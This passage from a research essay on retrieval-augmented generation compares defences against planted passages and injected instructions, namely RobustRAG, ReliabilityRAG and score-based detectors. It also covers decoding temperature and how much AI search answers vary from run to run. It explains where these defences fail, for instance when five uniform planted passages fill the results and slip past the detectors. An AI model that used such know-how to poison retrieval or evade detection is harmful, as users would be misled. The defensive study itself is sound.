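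Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for. When one passage repeated a false text ten times, the keyword method raised Mistral's accuracy from 16% under ordinary RAG to 72% and cut the attack success rate from 80% to 15%. The guarantee is suited to evaluating the system rather than to showing users, because calculating it requires clean passages and the correct answer.

RobustRAG's tests covered only questions that a single passage can answer. Dahal and Xiong tried an adapted version of the keyword method on five passages. With one planted passage per question, the number of answers judged to endorse the planted claim fell from 42 to 20 out of 100 on Natural Questions, but only from 35 to 34 on HotpotQA, whose questions need several passages. A passage that holds half of the answer can't provide a useful vote, and if the adaptation kept the published threshold, the small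 number of replies may also have let planted keywords through.

### Voting on documents instead of words

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoid reducing the evidence to keywords. Their method uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to keep. For the burns question it would work like this:

1. The model answers from each of the five pages alone, and the system drops any page that yields "I don't know". Suppose this time that all five give an answer, and the fourth again recommends ice.
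2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. "Ice" contradicts the other four, which are compatible with one another.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no contradictions, here pages 1, 2, 3 and 5. If two sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The model reads those four pages together and writes the final answer.

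In Shen and colleagues' example, two of the five documents are planted. Two sets of three documents tie, and the system keeps documents 1, 2 and 3 over 1, 2 and 5 because they rank higher. Preferring higher-ranked documents makes sense if attackers find it harder to reach the top of a search ranking. But if the contradiction checker missed the conflicts between page 4 and pages 1, 2 and 3, the set containing the planted page would tie with the correct set and win on rank.

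If the checker is perfect and the genuine documents don't contradict one another, the method keeps all the genuine documents and no others whenever they are in the majority. When the checker is imperfect, the proof holds only if at most one document in five is planted. The chance of keeping a planted document then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, once that number is large enough.

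However, the proof also requires that the checker rarely report a contradiction between two genuine answers, and the permitted rate falls as documents are added. The rate must be below 6.25% with eight genuine documents and below 0.625% with 80. The checker Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures also reflect other kinds of mistake, but they give little reason to assume the condition holds in practice.

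The measured results are better than the theory might suggest. Shen and colleagues put an injected instruction in one of ten documents and ran everything at temperature 0. These are GPT-4o-mini's results:

| Method | Natural Questions, clean | Planted document first | Planted document last | Biographies, clean | Planted document first | Planted document last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
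| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost less than a point on clean evidence in both tests, and it did much better than RobustRAG on biographies, where keeping only keywords discards most of the content.

Finding the largest consistent set could take too long for 50 documents, so the system draws 20 pairs of documents, favouring high-ranked ones, and looks for the largest consistent set of pairs. The choice of documents is random, but the model still answers at temperature 0. Shen and colleagues report that accuracy held up fairly well even when the bottom 20 of the 50 documents were planted. But with their default weights, those 20 documents together receive less than 4% of the draws, so the system hardly reads them. One planted document at the top of the ranking lowered GPT-4o-mini's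 accuracy on Natural Questions from 68.6% to 60.8%.

Neither method checks whether the majority is right. If three of five pages recommend ice through an honest mistake, both methods will tend to recommend it too. Both methods also need enough genuine pages that contain the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such pages help even without a vote. When they added more correct texts to the collection, the success rate of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, partly because the search returned fewer of the planted texts.

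### Disagreement as a warning sign

Sampling several answers can show how the model's probability is split between them, which a single greedy answer cannot. A system could draw five answers and raise an alarm unless all five match. In the two-answer model, the chance of an alarm is 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. At p = 0.6 that is 91%, so the alarm would flag most attacks that leave the probability split nearly evenly.

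At p = 0.9 the chance falls to 41%, and at p = 0.99 to 5%. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so answers agree just as often when the model is 99% sure of the planted answer as when it is 99% sure of the correct one. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore miss the most harmful attacks, in which the model almost always gives the planted answer, and it would go off on difficult questions with no planted evidence.

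Comparing answers generated from each passage separately is more informative than sampling repeatedly from one prompt that contains all the passages. Suppose one of five passages is planted, and it leads the model to put all its probability on "ice" when the five share a prompt. Every sample from that prompt will be "ice", but the separate answers will still split four to one. This disagreement also disappears if the attacker planted all five passages.

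Dahal and Xiong found a collapse of this kind in detectors that look at the search results instead of the answers. One detector measures the gap between the passages' retrieval scores, and another measures how widely the scores are dispersed. If either figure is unusual, the system declines to answer. The researchers set the thresholds to give false alarms on about 1% of clean questions, then counted how many answers containing the planted text each detector would have blocked:

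| Questions | Planted passages per question | Answers with planted text | Blocked by gap | Blocked by dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 59 | 59 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 32 | 36 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 1 | 1 |

A single planted passage scores well above the genuine ones because its author wrote it to match the question. But on HotpotQA, five planted passages took all five places, and their scores were similar to one another. Even with false alarms allowed on 20% of clean questions, the detectors blocked at most four of the 96 answers.

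One of the other detectors, which flagged unusually low minimum scores, ranked every HotpotQA context with five planted passages as less suspicious than every clean one. Flagging unusually high minimum scores would have separated them perfectly. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse the rule because that would have fitted the detector to an attack they had already seen. The result suggests that evidence can be suspicious because it is too uniform. None of these studies tested whether disagreement between sampled answers can detect planted documents.

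### Comparing the four options

Suppose a system retrieves five pages, one of them planted. When the model reads them together, the planted answer has a probability of 0.4 on one question and 0.6 on another. For the vote on separate pages, assume that the model answers greedily from each page, that at least two genuine pages lead to the correct answer, and that the other genuine pages lead to "I don't know":

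| Method | Planted answer, p = 0.4 | Planted answer, p = 0.6 | Two runs agree | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| One sampled answer | 40% | 60% | 52% | 1 |
| Vote of five, shared pages | 32% | 68% | 57% | 5 |
| Vote of five, separate pages | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The last row depends on that assumption about the genuine pages. If only one of them led to the correct answer, the vote would be tied, and if none did, the planted answer would win every time.

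The two votes use the same number of calls, but the calls on separate pages have shorter prompts, with one page each instead of five. RobustRAG's keyword method needs one more call to write the final answer. With ten passages, Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, even though it makes about ten times as many calls. ReliabilityRAG needs 11 calls for ten documents, plus 45 comparisons by the smaller model.

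## Deployed systems: who sets the decoding and how much answers vary

Many operators can't choose freely between greedy and sampled decoding, because several leading hosted models no longer let them change the temperature. People who use AI search products through a web page have no temperature setting.

### Who can still set the temperature

Anthropic no longer lets users choose between greedy and sampled decoding in several recent Claude models. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September 2026. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, requests must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset, top-p can only be 0.99, and top-k is unavailable, so greedy decoding is impossible. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that the restriction on sampling settings carries over from Claude Opus 5.

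Setting any of the three parameters on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can produce an error, according to the 7 October entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). An entry from 3 November warns that text generated with other values on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack Anthropic's watermark, so that model apparently still accepts them.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores all three settings for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error that would alert the developer, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* as of June 2026. A researcher who requests T = 0 there gets the model's usual sampling, as with DeepSeek's reasoning models, and could mistakenly report it as greedy decoding.

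OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, users report that reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 does when effort is "none". According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, developers can't set the temperature on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

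These limits affect how to read some earlier results. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 supports "none", so the greedy runs in *RAG-Stress* probably describe that model with its reasoning switched off. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, another forum thread, developers found that GPT-5 mini and nano accept only a temperature of 1. If the full GPT-5 has the same limit, Amirshahi and colleagues sampled its answers at T = 1 in their health study, although their paper gives no temperature.

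When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it still let developers set the temperature, which defaulted to 1.0. Its developer guide strongly recommended keeping the default because lower values could cause looping or weaker reasoning. Google has since released Gemini 4, for which the advice may differ.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any decoding rule, but some developers advise against greedy decoding. In its model card for Qwen3 (April 2025), Alibaba recommends T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 when the model reasons before answering, and warns that greedy decoding can worsen answers and cause endless repetition. DeepSeek gave similar advice for its R1 model in January 2025. Faghih and colleagues used a setting that the developer discourages when they tested the repeatability of Qwen3 8B with extended reasoning.

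On hosted reasoning models, effort is often the main setting users can still adjust, and it can affect what evidence the model retrieves as well as how it answers. Anthropic warns that at low effort, Fable 5.1 is more likely than its predecessor to answer from memory instead of calling a search tool. Skipping the search keeps planted pages from misleading the model, but it also prevents the model from using correct ones.

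### Research settings and product settings

Most researchers studying misleading documents or injected instructions work at or near temperature 0:

| Study | Misleading material | Main setting | Other settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Planted passages | Greedy | – |
| Shen and colleagues | Injected instructions | T = 0 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues | Swapped names | Greedy | – |
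| Zhou, Chen and colleagues | One false statement | Greedy | T = 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | Injected instructions | Greedy | T = 0.3 and 0.7, with top-p |
| Zou and colleagues | Planted passages | T = 0.1 | T = 1.0 |
| Dekel and colleagues | Planted passages | T = 0.1 | Five values from 0 to 1.0 |
| Fasolino | Altered passages | T = 0.1 | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Swapped names | T = 0.6 or 0.7, top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
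| Liu and colleagues | Injected instructions | Temperature and top-k sampling, five answers | – |

Eight of the ten used T = 0 or 0.1 for their main experiments, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 offers only T = 1.

The two-answer model, used earlier to bound the greedy attack success rate from a sampled one, can also bound the sampled rate from a greedy one. If the greedy rate is g, the rate under sampling at T = 1 is between g/2 and (1 + g)/2. For example, a greedy rate of 90% is compatible with a sampled rate of 45% to 95%, and a greedy rate of 2% with a sampled rate of 1% to 51%. So a low attack success rate at temperature 0 is, on its own, weak evidence that a product running at T = 1 is safe.

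The measured differences are much smaller than these limits allow. In the attack checks described earlier, average success rates changed by about six points at most. I expect averages from T = 0 to carry over roughly to sampled products facing similar attacks, though few of those checks used current frontier models. Results for individual questions carry over less well, because a question that a study recorded as safe at T = 0 could still produce the planted answer for some users.

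The proof of RobustRAG's guarantee relies on greedy decoding, which makes each genuine page always lead to the same answer. At T = 1 those answers vary, so a majority that withstands one planted page on one run might not withstand it on the next.

An operator who can't lower the temperature can get much the same effect by sampling several answers and taking a vote among them, though this takes more compute.

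### Asking AI search products the same question again

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) measured how often AI search products repeat their answers. In July 2026, the researchers, from a German university and a German AI research centre, put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their public web pages, without logging in. They asked each product every question 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States, and collected 60,000 responses in four days. All the questions called for a list, such as five robot vacuum cleaners that suit a flat with pets.

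| Product | Two runs put the same item first | Overlap between two lists | Cases in which the first item varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 0.63 | 67% |
| Gemini | 66% | 0.60 | 74% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 0.57 | 81% |
| All three | 68% | 0.60 | 74% |

Overlap is the same measure as for retrieved documents earlier. A case is one question on one product for one country.

If one item came first on 80% of a question's runs and a rival came first on the other 20%, two runs would have the same first item 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). But stability varied widely between questions. The first item never changed in 315 of the 1,200 cases, and the whole list stayed the same in 65. Differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, product and country together accounted for less than 5%.

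Repeating a question a few times often failed to identify the most frequent first item. When the top two first items were within 10 percentage points of each other in frequency, eight runs identified the more frequent one 51% of the time, and 25 runs did so 60% of the time. An auditor checking whether a planted answer or the correct one is more common would have the same difficulty if the two were nearly tied.

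Switching products changed the answers more than asking the same product again did. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, Perplexity listed the same three in all 100 answers, and none of them was Kambala, which ChatGPT and Gemini always put first.

The researchers did not check whether answers were right, and they excluded questions with a single answer. A yes-or-no question about ice and burns might well get more consistent replies.

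Cited sources tend to vary more than answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources while the wording of the answers stayed similar. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), which tested a commercial product that searches the web and writes a long report, found the lowest agreement. Across ten runs of the same prompt, the median overlap between two reports was about 0.12 for the organisations and other entities they mentioned, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited.

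Two studies of brand visibility, which companies track to see how often AI products mention them, found more agreement. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, measured an overlap in cited websites of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Matching websites is an easier test than matching full addresses, because two answers can cite different pages of the same website. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, compared up to ten runs of each prompt made within 24 hours. The overlap in brands mentioned was 0.46 to 0.48 for consumer electronics and telecommunications, higher than the overlap in sources.

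Repeating a search very rarely produces an identical AI Overview, the summary Google shows above some search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 17,867 pairs in which the same trending query came up on different days. Google made the same choice about whether to show an overview in 95.92% of pairs. Among pairs where both searches produced an overview, the text was identical in 0.06% and the set of cited addresses in 0.24%. Some of the differences may reflect changes in the news between searches, and the text comparison counts even a harmless rewording as a difference.

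### Why these audits can't isolate decoding

Suppose two products each recommend ice for burns, as a planted page does, on half of all runs. The first uses greedy decoding and gives the planted answer whenever its search finds that page, which happens half the time. The second always retrieves the same pages and samples its answer, recommending ice with probability 0.5. With either product, two runs agree half the time, so an outside auditor who sees only the answers can't tell them apart.

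Real products have further sources of variation. They may rewrite the user's question before searching, send requests to different model versions, run experiments on some users, or tailor results to a person's history and location. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues avoided personalisation from logged-in accounts, and found that answers generated minutes apart were no more alike than answers generated further apart. They still could not separate the effects of retrieval, generation and routing. ChatGPT also determined automatically whether to search. In the study by Schulte and colleagues, only 42.2% of ChatGPT runs included a citation, so some answers may have used no documents.

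Retrieval probably explains part of the variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues scored the similarity of ranked lists from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top positions. Pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same question averaged 0.73, rising to 0.82 when they shared both the reported search query and the cited websites. The remaining difference can't be attributed to sampling alone, because two answers can draw on different pages from the same websites. Pairs with matching searches may also come more often from questions with stable answers.

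*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that the sources in Google's AI products were less consistent than those in ordinary Google Search. It also found that, after small edits to queries, AI Overviews with more similar sources had more similar text (a correlation of 0.62).

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) points out that repeated runs may share stored search results. An auditor who repeats a question within minutes could therefore underestimate how much answers vary between users. Even with greedy decoding and identical documents, answers can vary with server load.

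### Replaying saved documents

The company that runs a product could separate these causes by logging the rewritten search queries, the retrieved passages in order, the full prompt, the exact model version, and the decoding and effort settings for each response. Engineers could then send the saved prompt to the same model version many times without searching again. Any variation between those replays comes from generation. If the model allows greedy decoding, repeating the replays with it on a server built for repeatable output removes the variation due to sampling.

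The results can show how much of the variation comes from each stage. Let p be the probability of the planted answer with one saved set of documents, and let m be the average of p over all the saved sets. The total variance of the outcome is then:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between document sets

The first term on the right comes from generation and the second from retrieval. Suppose the company saves 20 searches for the burns question. Ten include the planted page and give p = 0.9, and ten do not and give p = 0.1. The average p is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 (36%) comes from sampling and 0.16 from the retrieved documents.

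Switching this product to greedy decoding would remove the first term but raise the second to 0.25, because every p would round to 0 or 1. Each replay would give exactly the same answer, but two users with separate searches would still get different answers half the time.

Outside researchers can only approximate this test. They could download the pages a product cites and give them to a fixed model version, but the product's model may have received other pages and different instructions. With Claude Fable 5.1, they could measure how much answers vary at T = 1 but couldn't compare that with greedy decoding. They could do both with an open-weight model.

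Replays through a hosted model are also possible only until the provider retires it. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November, which gave anyone with saved prompts two months to replay them there.
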